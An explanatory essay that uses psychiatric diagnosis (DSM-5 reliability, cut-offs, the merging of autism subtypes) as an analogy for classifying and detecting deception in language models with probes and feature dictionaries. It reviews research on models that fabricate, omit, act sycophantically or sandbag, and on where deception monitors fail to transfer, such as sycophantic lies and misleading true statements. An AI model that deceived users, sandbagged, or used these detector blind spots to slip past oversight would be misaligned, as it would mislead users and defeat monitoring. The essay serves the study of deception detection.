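Eiko Fried, a clinical psychologist, argues that psychiatrists should stop expecting to discover the correct boundaries between disorders. *Mental Disorders as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (Fried, March 2026) compares disorders to biological species. Giraffes have long necks, powerful hearts and grasping tongues because these properties support one another; a long neck requires a strong heart, and a grasping tongue helps the animal eat from trees. But no single property makes an animal a giraffe, and every giraffe is slightly different. A species is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together, and its boundaries are often unclear.

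Mental health problems cluster for similar reasons. Severe fear leads to avoidance, sleepless nights lead to poor concentration, and poverty or trauma can contribute to many problems at once. Because these links are only tendencies, people with the same diagnosis will differ, many people will qualify for more than one diagnosis, and few boundaries between disorders will be sharp. Fried regards these often-criticized features of the DSM as the natural result of sorting problems linked in this way into separate disorders.

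Some boundaries are still better than others. Fried points out that beavers and giraffes are much easier to tell apart than bonobos and chimpanzees, and that some combinations of properties rarely occur. The few categories that taxometric studies support could be as distinct as beavers and giraffes. Superficial resemblance can also mislead. A lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to many other fish, even though fish look like a natural group. Fried therefore wants clusters to include causes, life history and response to treatment as well as symptoms.

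When the data allow several reasonable boundaries, Fried would choose between them by purpose. Biologists use different definitions of a species for different kinds of work, and Fried expects psychiatry to need different classifications for treatment, research and deciding who qualifies for services. With feature dictionaries, similarly, a monitor could use one broad deception score to select transcripts for review, while a researcher studying how models hide mistakes could use narrow features. Neither choice would establish the true number of kinds of deception.

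Fried also warns against treating a label as an explanation. A diagnosis of generalised anxiety disorder summarises a set of problems that include bad sleep, but it does not cause someone to sleep badly. Likewise, "the deception feature was active" may only summarise how a transcript reads. Steering can show whether the feature also affects what the model does.

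## Studies of agreement and prediction

Even a real difference between cases isn't useful if two people who read the same transcript disagree about which side it falls on. Psychiatrists test agreement by having two clinicians diagnose the same patients separately. They also check how well a diagnosis predicts facts from outside the interview, such as how badly the patient is coping. Both kinds of study are relevant to granularity, because each extra label or cut-off gives people another way to disagree.

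### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two judges read the same 1,000 transcripts and each flags 50 as deceptive, with 25 flagged by both. The judges agree on these 25 and on the 925 that neither flagged, or 95% of the transcripts. Two judges who each flagged 50 transcripts at random would still agree on about 90%, because both would leave most transcripts unflagged.

Kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

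κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₑ is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.905, so kappa is 0.045 / 0.095, or about 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each judge had flagged 500 transcripts and they had still agreed on 95% of all transcripts, kappa would have been 0.90.

When both judges flag the same share P of transcripts, kappa also gives the chance that a transcript flagged by one judge was flagged by the other. That chance is P + κ(1 − P). In the example it is 0.5, which matches the 25 shared flags out of 50.

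The same judges can get very different kappas on different samples. Suppose each judge catches 90% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and their errors are independent. If a tenth of the transcripts are deceptive, kappa is 0.80. If one in a thousand is deceptive, kappa is 0.07, because most flags are then false alarms and the two judges rarely make the same one. A high kappa on a test set with many deceptive transcripts is therefore weak evidence of how well reviewers would agree on a model's ordinary traffic.

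### The DSM-5 field trials

While preparing the fifth edition of the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association tested how well clinicians agreed on 23 of its diagnoses. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier and colleagues, 2013) reports the results. Eleven academic centres took patients as they arrived, including those with several disorders or unclear symptoms. Two clinicians separately interviewed each patient in their usual way, then filled in a computerised checklist of symptoms. Neither knew of any earlier diagnosis. The second interview took place between four hours and two weeks after the first, according to the companion article, *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*.

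The table shows some of the results. The verbal ratings come from Regier and colleagues, who call a kappa below 0.20 unacceptable, 0.20 to 0.39 questionable, 0.40 to 0.59 good, and 0.60 to 0.79 very good.

| Diagnosis | Combined kappa | Kappa at each site | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (mainly dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75, 0.80 | Very good |
| Autism spectrum disorder | 0.69 | 0.66, 0.72 | Very good |
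| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.63, 0.69 | Very good |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34, 0.75 | Good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39, 0.50 | Good |
| Major depression in adults | 0.28 | 0.13, 0.25, 0.27, 0.42 | Questionable |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.20 | Questionable |
| Mixed anxiety and depression in adults | 0.00 | −0.04, 0.19 | Unacceptable |

Two of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry had some of the lowest agreement between clinicians. At the Houston site, 36% of patients had major depression and the kappa for that diagnosis was 0.25, so a patient whom one clinician diagnosed with it had about a 52% chance of getting the same diagnosis from the other. For post-traumatic stress disorder, the chance was about 82%.

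Part of the trouble was that many patients had more than one disorder. Regier and colleagues describe how one clinician might record post-traumatic stress, depression, anxiety and alcohol problems, while another decides that post-traumatic stress accounts for all the symptoms. They then agree about post-traumatic stress and disagree about the other diagnoses, although they may have noticed the same symptoms. Overlapping labels for transcripts could cause similar disagreements. If one reviewer marks a transcript as both "deception" and "concealment" and another marks only "concealment", agreement on deception will look poor unless the instructions specify whether the narrower label implies the broader one.

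Mixed anxiety and depression was a new diagnosis for people who fall between two existing diagnoses. Clinicians could not reliably distinguish it from either one. Adding a label for intermediate cases replaces one unclear boundary with two, although it is a natural response when two categories are hard to tell apart.

The trials also offer a way to study rare labels. A random sample would have included few patients with the rarer disorders, so each centre deliberately took more of them. The analysis then weighted the results to match the clinic's real mix of patients. Researchers could do the same with transcripts by reading a larger share of those that a monitor flags and giving each flagged transcript less weight. Without the weighting, kappa would measure agreement on a mix of transcripts that never occurs in practice.

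### How much agreement is enough

The dispute about these numbers began before they were known. Early in 2012, members of the DSM-5 team argued that psychiatry should expect kappas like those of other medical diagnoses made in ordinary clinics. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter in reply, pointed out that one of the studies used for comparison, on skin lesions in children, had described kappas of 0.39 to 0.43 as "poor". The letter called it a step backward for psychiatry to accept values that other fields regard as unreliable.

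When the results of the DSM-5 field trials came out, Psychiatric News (2012) quoted David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, on the "good to very good reliability of most diagnoses". That is correct on the trials' own scale, since 14 of the 23 diagnoses reached 0.40. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, called them mixed. In *Seven reasons why binary diagnostic categories should be replaced*, Lahey, Tiemeier and Krueger (2022) put depression and generalised anxiety in the "unacceptable" range, whereas Regier and colleagues had called the same two figures "questionable".

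The defenders have a good argument about method, because earlier trials often made agreement easier. In the DSM-III trials, both clinicians rated the same interview for a third of the patients. For the DSM-IV, researchers chose their patients carefully, used structured interviews and often had two clinicians watch the same videotape. The criteria for major depression did not change between the DSM-IV and the DSM-5, so new wording cannot explain the low figure, which probably reflects how clinicians had been using the diagnosis all along.

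That explains the low kappas but doesn't make them more useful to a patient. Regier and colleagues concede that a single assessment may not be enough for some diagnoses. Interpreters must also choose the conditions under which they measure agreement. Two reviewers will agree more if they read the same highlighted passage of a transcript than if each has to find it in a long session, but the second arrangement is closer to what a safety team does.

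### The price of a cut-off

Two diagnoses of the same person can differ even when the ratings behind them are similar. Lahey and colleagues illustrate this with 288 children whose parents rated them twice, 7 to 14 days apart, on the nine DSM-IV symptoms of depression, using a scale from 0 to 3 for each symptom. The intraclass correlation between the two total scores was 0.83, where 1 would mean every child got the same score both times. When the researchers counted only ratings of 2 or 3 as symptoms, the correlation fell to 0.74. For a yes-or-no diagnosis of major depression based on those symptoms, kappa was 0.44.

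Only 34.6% of the children who met the criteria the first time still met them the second time. The published figures fit a table in which 26 children met the criteria at first, 9 of them still did later, and 3 others met them only the second time. The parents' ratings were almost as consistent as before, but a small change in one rating can change whether a child meets the criteria.

Lahey and colleagues warn that an intraclass correlation and a kappa are not directly comparable, but we can estimate how much of the drop from 0.83 to 0.44 comes from the cut-off alone. If a bell-shaped score has a correlation of 0.83 between two occasions, cutting it at the median both times gives a kappa of 0.62. Setting the cut-off so that about 6.6% of children score above it, the average here, gives about 0.52. The cut-off therefore accounts for most of the drop. Skewed scores, chance, and the DSM's rules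 about which symptoms must be present could account for the rest.

Cut-offs also weaken prediction. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) set out the mathematics in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*. Suppose a score X and an outcome Y both follow bell curves and have a correlation r. If a researcher replaces X with a yes-or-no version, the correlation becomes

r × h / √(pq)

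where p and q are the shares of cases above and below the cut, and h is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. At the median, p and q are both 0.5 and h is 0.399, so the multiplier is 0.80. For a cut that separates the top 5%, h is 0.103 and the multiplier is 0.47.

| Cases above the cut | Correlation multiplied by | Cases needed to match the uncut score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 1.6 times as many |
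| 16% | 0.66 | 2.3 times as many |
| 5% | 0.47 | 4.5 times as many |
| 1% | 0.27 | 14 times as many |

The loss grows as the cut moves towards the extremes because a cut treats all cases on the same side as identical. With a cut at the top 1%, an average case and one that just misses the cut both count as "no", so nearly all the differences between cases disappear.

A cutoff at the 99th percentile, like the one in Anthropic's monitor, does little harm when used to choose which transcripts to read. But a researcher who later wants to find out what kinds of task make a model deceptive might need about 14 times as many transcripts if they kept only the flags instead of the scores. The exact multiplier assumes a bell curve, which feature strengths do not follow.

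*The Reliability and Validity of Discrete and Continuous Measures of Psychopathology* (Markon, Chmielewski and Miller, 2011) combined 58 studies with 59,575 participants. Continuous measures were 15% more reliable than yes-or-no measures and 37% more valid, meaning they correlated more strongly with other relevant facts. A 37% gain is about what one would expect from undoing a cut that separates the top quarter of a bell curve, and it is enough to reduce the sample a study needs by almost half. Markon and colleagues found little evidence of exceptions for any kind of sample or disorder, and they concluded that researchers should assume continuous measurement is better unless they have reason to think otherwise.

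These results favour recording degrees, whether an engineer uses one deception score or twelve.

### A cut-off on a straight line

Lahey helped set the DSM-IV's thresholds for disruptive behaviour in children and later rejected yes-or-no diagnoses. The researchers had plotted the number of symptoms against how impaired the children were, hoping to find a point where impairment jumped. The plots were almost always straight lines. For oppositional defiant disorder, a pattern of angry and defiant behaviour, they chose an arbitrary level of impairment and used it to set the symptom threshold.

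A plot of this kind would be easy to make for a deception feature, with the feature's score on the horizontal axis and an independent rating of how badly the model misled its user on the vertical axis. If the rating rose suddenly at some score, that would be a reason to set the alarm threshold there. If it rose linearly, the threshold would depend on how many transcripts the reviewers had time to read.

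Lahey and colleagues add that children just below a threshold are often substantially distressed and are more likely than others to cross it later. If deception works the same way, transcripts slightly below an alarm level would be worth sampling too. That is an inference, and nobody seems to have checked whether mild deception in a model predicts worse deception after further training.

### When cutting loses nothing

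The argument against cut-offs holds only if the differences within each group are real. If cases form two groups and all the variation within each group is measurement error, a cut-off discards only that error.

Suppose half of a set of transcripts come from a model whose hidden trigger makes it lie, and half come from the same model without the trigger. A feature's scores average 4 in the first half and 0 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The raw score correlates at 0.89 with the presence of the trigger. A cut at 2 puts about 2% of each group on the wrong side, but the resulting yes-or-no score correlates at 0.95, so the cut improves the measurement in this case.

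In such a case, MacCallum and colleagues accept dividing scores at a cutoff if taxometric analysis supports two groups and the scores show a clear point between them. They add that differences within the groups may still matter. For example, a model might tell small or large lies when its trigger is present, and the cutoff would hide that difference.

Cutting a graded variable into two groups can improve a result by chance, so the improvement is not enough to show that the groups exist. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 50 cases from a population with a true correlation of 0.30 and no groups. Cutting at the median raised the correlation in 24% of the samples. With 300 cases per sample, it did so in about 4%. An engineer with 50 labelled transcripts could easily find that an on-or-off feature works better than a graded one and wrongly conclude that the transcripts fall into two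 groups.

Their other exception is a measure with many cases at one extreme, such as cigarettes smoked per day, where the zeros identify non-smokers. A feature's activations are also zero on nearly every token, but those zeros are a by-product of the sparsity penalty, so they do not justify a cut by themselves.

Cut-offs can also make a narrow concept look more useful than it is. MacCallum and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on only one of two scores, which had a correlation of 0.50. An analysis of the original scores correctly gave the second score a weight of zero. After they cut both scores at the median, the second appeared to have a statistically significant effect of its own. Cutting the first score had removed some of its information, and the second score supplied part of what was missing.

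Toffalini and colleagues' rule for subtypes would require engineers to test whether concealment predicts anything beyond the overall deception score. Engineers who run this test should therefore use graded scores for both. If the features are recorded only as on or off, concealment could pass just because the cut-off removed information from the overall score.

### Three labels for autism, then one

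Before the DSM-5, a child with autistic symptoms could receive one of several diagnoses, including autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder, and a residual category, pervasive developmental disorder not otherwise specified. *Sites Differ in How They Diagnose Autism, Supporting Need for DSM Revisions* (Psychiatric News, 2011) describes a large study, led by the psychologist Catherine Lord, in which expert centres differed dramatically in how they assigned these three diagnoses. The centres also differed in how the diagnoses related to children's test scores, especially for verbal IQ, language level and the core symptoms of autism.

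The second finding is more damaging because a label that depends mainly on language at one centre and on something else at another has no single meaning. Pooling the centres' data would mix several classifications under the same names. Researchers could have adjusted for a difference in strictness alone. In NewYork-Presbyterian's *Diagnoses of Autism Spectrum Disorders Vary Widely Across Clinics*, Lord recommended dropping the subcategories and reporting each person's results on agreed tests.

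The DSM-5 merged the old subtypes into a single diagnosis, autism spectrum disorder, and added graded ratings to describe how individuals differ. In the field trials, the merged diagnosis had a kappa of 0.69. At one site it covered 24% of patients, compared with 23% for the old subtypes together. At the other site the share fell from 26% to 19%, and Regier and colleagues found that the patients who no longer qualified had moved to a new diagnosis, social communication disorder.

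They present autism as one of several disorders that did well after becoming broader or more graded. But the trials did not have clinicians apply the old subtypes to the same patients, so they cannot show how much the merger improved agreement. Broad diagnoses can also have low agreement. Regier and colleagues attribute the low kappas for depression and generalised anxiety partly to how varied the patients with those diagnoses are. And merging labels automatically raises agreement if clinicians had disagreed about which of those labels to apply, even if the distinction was worth keeping. The merger also did not settle whether autism has a natural boundary with the rest of the population, which taxometric studies have left open.

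Lord's finding suggests checking whether different teams mean the same thing by "concealment" before treating it as a subtype of deception. Each team could label the same transcripts and compare its labels with measured properties, such as whether the model left out a fact or stated a false one. If one team used "concealment" for omissions and another based it on the model's apparent motive, it would be safer to merge the subtypes into one deception label and rate omission and falsehood separately.

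### What happens when the prompt changes

A direction in a model's activations can also vary with how researchers measure it. Noël (2026) tested this in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, using evaluation awareness, a model's sense that it is being tested. Researchers usually find such a direction by averaging the activations on prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average on prompts that resemble ordinary use. The method does not specify how the prompts should announce a test.

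Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six of suggesting ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and placed the same tasks inside each. Two directions had a cosine of 0.9995 when only the tasks changed, but 0.37 when the wording changed. Only 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings.

The wording also changed the conclusions. Noël scored each direction by how well it separated 400 other prompts into tests and ordinary use, then checked whether larger models scored higher. Among four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and score was +0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another. Both pairs used the same words to announce the test and differed only in how they suggested ordinary use. Two published studies had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with size, and Noël could reproduce either result by changing the wording.

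The model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Most of the rest came from models responding differently to the same wording, so testing more tasks would barely help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of a comparison between models was 0.018 with one wording. It would rise to only 0.021 with unlimited tasks, but to 0.54 with unlimited wordings.

Some of these findings may be specific to the experiment. The four models had similar scores after averaging over wordings, so there may have been little real difference to detect. The wordings were also designed to vary, though the published results fell within the range they produced. Another team's prompts used tasks that varied more in form, and a single task gave a poor estimate of the direction, so adding tasks helps in some designs. Noël did not test deception, but researchers often use the same subtraction to find directions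 for truthfulness and refusal.

Averaging directions over several wordings should make them more repeatable. If two single directions have an average cosine c, and the wordings are independent, two averages of k directions each have an expected cosine of about

kc / (1 + (k − 1)c)

Psychologists use the same formula to predict how much more reliable a test becomes with more questions. With c = 0.37, six wordings would give about 0.78, and it would take about 15 to reach 0.90. A team that builds a deception direction from one pair of instructions, such as "answer honestly" and "answer deceptively", is relying on the equivalent of a one-question test.

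A feature dictionary avoids part of this problem because rewording a prompt does not change the dictionary's directions, although many of them do change with the training seed. But researchers often choose the "deception feature" by finding the features whose activations differ most between two sets of prompts. Different wordings could then lead them to different features, which they might mistake for separate subtypes of deception. It would be better to repeat the search with several wordings and keep the features that appear in most of the searches.

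### Whether labellers agree about a feature

Far fewer studies have measured agreement on feature labels than on diagnoses. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two people judged proposed interpretations of 40 features. They agreed 92.5% of the time (kappa 0.83) on whether an interpretation was plausible enough to pass. They agreed 70% of the time (kappa 0.58) on whether to label the relation between what activates a feature and what the feature does to the model's output "equivalent", "shift" or "break".

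The first result is excellent and the second good by the standards of the DSM-5 trials. But the task was easier than a clinician's because both people were judging an existing interpretation. Two people might both accept "secrecy in interactions" as a fair name for a feature even if one would have named it "confidential business" and the other "lying".

Automated labelling usually has two steps. One language model reads examples that activate a feature and writes a description, and another uses the description to predict which new examples will activate the feature. The label's score is the share of correct predictions. For *C²R* (2026), three people carried out the same process on 30 features, making 450 predictions each. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the scores people and the model gave features was only 0.74.

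Both figures can be right because a label's score depends on a handful of predictions, and a few disagreements can change the ranking of features whose scores are close. The match rate isn't corrected for chance, and neither was the 95% agreement between the two judges of transcripts. *C²R* treats the results as good enough to use the model in place of people. That seems reasonable for comparing whole dictionaries, where errors on single features partly cancel out, but less so for deciding whether one deception feature has the right label.

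Scores depend on the procedure as well as the labeller. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices in the labelling pipeline account for most of the variation in automated scores. For probes, Noël compared twelve ways of carrying out the same published method, which differed in details such as which tokens to leave out. These differences accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, far more than the models did. Two teams may therefore report different scores for the same concealment feature because their software differs.

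Having labellers name the same deception features independently would be a more direct test, although other people would then have to judge which names mean the same thing. Sample size would be another difficulty. With 40 features, the kappas in *From Input to Output* have standard errors of about 0.1, the most that the DSM-5 trials allowed. A dozen deception features from one dictionary would be too few for a useful estimate, so researchers would have to combine features from several dictionaries or have the labellers judge transcripts instead.

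## Transfer tests of deception detectors

People can agree on which transcripts are deceptive even if the model represents different kinds of deception as unrelated things. In a transfer test, researchers check for this by training a probe on one kind of deception and testing it on another. If the model represents deception as one thing, a probe trained on invented facts should also detect flattery and hidden mistakes. If it detects only invented facts, the model may represent the other kinds separately, and a monitor may need a probe or a feature for each.

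Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below that means the detector tends to rank honest answers above lies.

### Which kinds to compare

A transfer test needs a list of kinds of deception, and researchers disagree about what belongs on it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies misleading outputs by subject, by mechanism, and by whether they are a side effect of training or serve a goal, for a total of 36 combinations. Subjects include facts about the world and the model's confidence, sources or abilities. The mechanisms are fabrication, which states something false; omission, which leaves out something relevant; and pragmatic distortion, which uses true statements to give a false impression.

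A model might make the same overstatement about the evidence for an anxiety supplement because it lacks information, because training rewarded it for agreeing with users, or because it has a goal such as keeping the user engaged. Telling these causes apart takes evidence about the model's incentives or internal activity as well as the text.

Shi and colleagues also examined 50 benchmarks. All 50 test fabrication, nine test omission, and only three touch on pragmatic distortion. A probe could therefore do well on most available tests and still miss a model that misleads people with true statements.

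Definitions of deception also differ. Shi and colleagues count any output that systematically causes or maintains false beliefs, which includes honest mistakes such as a made-up citation. Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest answers from open models, counts a statement as a lie only if it contradicts the model's consistent answer when nothing pressures it to lie. Deception in the broader sense is less likely to have a single internal signature, because the internal states behind mistakes and lies may have little in common.

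### Why a single score is hard to interpret

A probe can fail to transfer even when all lies share a direction. Suppose every lie moves the activations by 1 unit along a shared direction, and fabrications and omissions each add 3 units along their own separate directions. Random variation along each direction has a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe trained on the difference between the average activations for fabrications and honest answers will rely mainly on the fabrication direction. Its AUROC will be almost exactly 1 on fabrications but only 0.67 on omissions. A probe that used only the shared direction would reach 0.92 on both.

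Something similar happens in real activations. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on lies that Llama 3.1 8B told while role-playing. They tested it on lies about insider trading and on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). They then broke the activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-play data varied most, and retrained the probe on small subsets of these components.

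| How the researchers built the probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, using all the activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, using 19 components that a language model judged likely to generalise | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, using about 15 components chosen with labelled test-type examples | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained directly on the kind of lie in the test | 0.936 | 0.869 |

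The role-play data contained most of the information a probe needed to detect the other lies, but ordinary training gave too much weight to the wrong components. The best subsets of components came from a search that used labelled examples of the target lies. Their success shows that a transferable probe exists, but not how to find one for an unfamiliar kind of lie. The language model chose components without those labelled examples, and its choices helped much less with detecting sandbagging.

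Successful transfer can wrongly suggest that the lies in two datasets share a common form of deception. If both datasets use role-play to elicit lies, a probe that detects role-play will transfer well between them even if the lies have nothing else in common.

### A probe for each of 16 kinds of lie

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, asked whether a probe works better if it targets the right kind of deception. They built each probe from a pair of prompts, one telling the model to be honest and one telling it to deceive, both followed by the same factual sentence. They left out the sentence's last five tokens so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

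Researchers trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompts, the facts, the layer and the tokens they averaged over. The prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt explained 71.0%.

Next, they built probes from prompts for 16 kinds of deception in a 1991 taxonomy, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery. They tested these probes on ten datasets of the model's own answers.

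| Probe | Mean AUROC | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.689 | A standard honest-or-deceptive prompt pair |
| Best single probe | 0.721 | Performance on separate validation examples |
| Best probe for each dataset | 0.797 | Performance on that dataset, after testing them all |

The 0.797 is optimistic because the highest of many scores reflects luck as well as quality. If 16 probes all had a true AUROC of 0.70 and their measured scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest score would average about 0.75. To see how much was luck, Natarajan and colleagues repeatedly split each dataset in half. The same probe was best on both halves 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Much of the advantage is therefore probably real, but choosing a probe this way requires labelled examples of the lies one wants to catch.

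Natarajan and colleagues generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception to test a case where a monitor's designers know only which kind worries them. The matching probe ranked in the top three for eight kinds, compared with about three kinds expected by chance, and it beat the baseline for 12. Choosing a probe by kind therefore helps, but not reliably. The test doesn't confirm the 0.797, which comes from different data. Several of the artificial datasets were also easy for many of the probes.

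Sixteen kinds of deception may also be too many. When the researchers grouped probes whose scores rose and fell together, the deception probes formed four groups. Six of the probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, were nearly interchangeable. However, the probes for forgery and counterfeiting ended up in different groups, although the two words mean almost the same thing. Each kind had only one pair of prompts, so some of these differences may come from the prompts' wording, as in Noël's experiment.

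### Truth transfers, but sycophancy does not

The most detailed transfer results come from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They assembled true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. They also built a dataset of sycophantic lies. They asked Llama 3.3 70B each of a set of science and mathematics questions twice, first without context and then with an invented biography in which the user claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie.

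A probe trained on any of the five types of truth worked well on the other four, but its AUROC fell to about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. Probes trained and tested on the same kind, including sycophantic lies, had AUROCs above 0.95, so the model did represent those lies in a way a probe could detect.

The same probes scored about 0.55 on a dataset in which a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues labelled true statements in this dataset as lies, because the user expected false ones. A probe trained on these labels scored 0.28 on the five types of truth, as expected if the reversed labels had trained it to classify true statements as lies. This result is weak evidence about deception, because a model that outputs false statements at the user's request isn't deceiving anyone.

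The researchers also trained one probe on all the datasets, and it did about as well on each dataset as the best specialised probe. They conclude that a general direction exists, and that training on one kind of lie usually fails to find it. But the joint probe's training data included every kind of lie in the test. A linear probe in a space of 8,192 dimensions could also add up several narrow detectors, each inactive on the others' cases, and the sum would look general.

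A stricter test leaves one kind of lie out of training. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *The Geometry of Lies*, using the same Llama model and datasets mainly from Liars' Bench. Probes trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.732 on the others. Probes trained on every dataset except the one being tested averaged 0.850. Variety in the training data therefore helps detect an unfamiliar kind of lie. This is consistent with the lies having something in common, but variety may also help by cancelling out quirks of individual datasets.

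### Comparing two directions properly

Researchers often judge whether two probes detect the same thing by the cosine between their directions. Ying and colleagues show that a weighted version predicts transfer much better:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the two directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Σ gives little weight to directions along which the activations hardly vary, because those directions hardly affect either probe's scores.

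The ordinary and weighted cosines can differ greatly. Suppose activations vary along two uncorrelated axes, with a variance of 100 on the first and 1 on the second. Two probes with directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they seem nearly opposite. Their weighted cosine is 0.83, because both probes' scores depend mostly on the first axis, where they agree.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is partly a result of how the measure is defined. The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on that kind of data and detects lies in it almost perfectly, so a probe whose scores agree with it will also do well. The weighted cosine therefore doesn't explain why two kinds of lie share a direction,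 but it shows that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence that they are separate.

### Removing directions to see what remains

Ying and colleagues looked for general and specific directions separately. They trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another probe on what remained. Repeating this gave five orthogonal general directions, the first of which was 85% to 100% accurate on every dataset. After removing these directions and others shared by smaller groups of datasets, they trained probes on one kind of dataset at a time. These probes were accurate on their own kind but close to chance on the rest.

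They also erased all the linear information about one type of truth and retrained probes on the others. These probes still worked on the type they were trained on, but some no longer transferred to other types, and which transfers failed depended on which type had been erased. Some directions therefore seem to represent several types of truth but not all of them.

Ying and colleagues conclude that general, intermediate and narrow directions coexist, so reports of one truth direction and reports of many can both be right. This is more plausible than either extreme and resembles HiTOP's arrangement of broad and narrow dimensions. The evidence is weakest for the narrow directions, because once the shared information is removed, a probe may separate the remaining cases by some quirk of the dataset, and an AI model wrote most of the statements. Testing each narrow direction on a second, independently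 written dataset of the same kind would show whether it tracks that kind of truth or only a quirk of the original dataset.

Training can also change how differently a model represents kinds of deception. Probes trained on truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions, which had been further trained to act as assistants. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether it causes the behaviour. Poor transfer also doesn't show whether sycophancy and lying share a circuit, which only interventions can establish. The change suggests that a feature dictionary trained on a base model could have the wrong boundaries between concepts for the chat model, though this is an inference from probes.

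The best direction for detecting lies may not be the best one for preventing them. In a test of Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions, steering along most narrow directions slightly increased the model's preference for the correct answer, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced it. The effects were small, and the test favoured directions trained on facts.

### Fabrication, omission and exaggeration

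If the mechanism of a lie, such as fabrication, determined how the model represents it, probes should do best on lies that use the mechanism they were trained on. *Beyond Liars' Bench* looked for a consistent pattern by training probes on different mechanisms and testing them on four datasets from Liars' Bench. The table shows which addition to the standard training data gave the highest AUROC in Mistral Small 24B at an early and a later layer.

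| What the model lies about | Best addition, early layer | Best addition, later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Its identity, to win a game | Exaggeration | Fabrication |
| Knowing a user's gender, which it must keep secret | None | None |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | Fabrication | Omission |
| Whether it knows a hazardous answer | Omission | Omission |

No mechanism was best overall, and a mixture of all three was not the best on any dataset. Joint training succeeded in Ying and colleagues' experiment, but they tested their probe on the same kinds of data they had trained it on, whereas the test scenarios here were new. The mixture also contained fewer examples of each mechanism, because every run used 1,000 examples in total. The study included no significance tests, so small differences in the ranking may be noise.

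The same work compared probes trained on raw activations with probes trained on the strengths of 131,072 SAE features in Gemma 2 27B. Averaged over seven kinds of probe, AUROC differed by at most 0.04 between the two inputs on any dataset. The features also did about as well as the raw activations when the researchers trained probes on half of each test dataset and tested them on the other half. The dictionary therefore kept most of the information about these lies but did not make the probes transfer better.

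Another way to divide deception is by whether the model was instructed to deceive. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B some prompts with instructions to deceive and others with only a reason to. The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions.

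Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the other way around. Those trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, while the best probes trained on instructed deception reached 0.918 on spontaneous deception. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't explain this difference. One plausible reason is that probes trained on instructed lies learn to use an extra cue, the instruction itself. Luikham also suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe trained on it has to rely on something more general.

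The asymmetry was far larger when the probes had to name the mechanism.

| Share of cases labelled correctly | Fabrication | Omission | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on spontaneous, tested on instructed | 100% | 92% | 94% |
| Trained on instructed, tested on spontaneous | 16% | 39% | 99.5% |

When a probe is trained on lies a model was instructed to tell, the boundary it learns between fabrication and omission is nearly useless for lies the model tells unprompted. Instructions tend to produce clear, extreme examples, as artificial admixture does in psychiatric samples. An engineer who wants separate alarms for different mechanisms of deception should take the training examples from spontaneous behaviour, though these are harder to collect. Luikham, however, obtained few spontaneous fabrications and studied only one model.

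### Lies and honest answers in the same words

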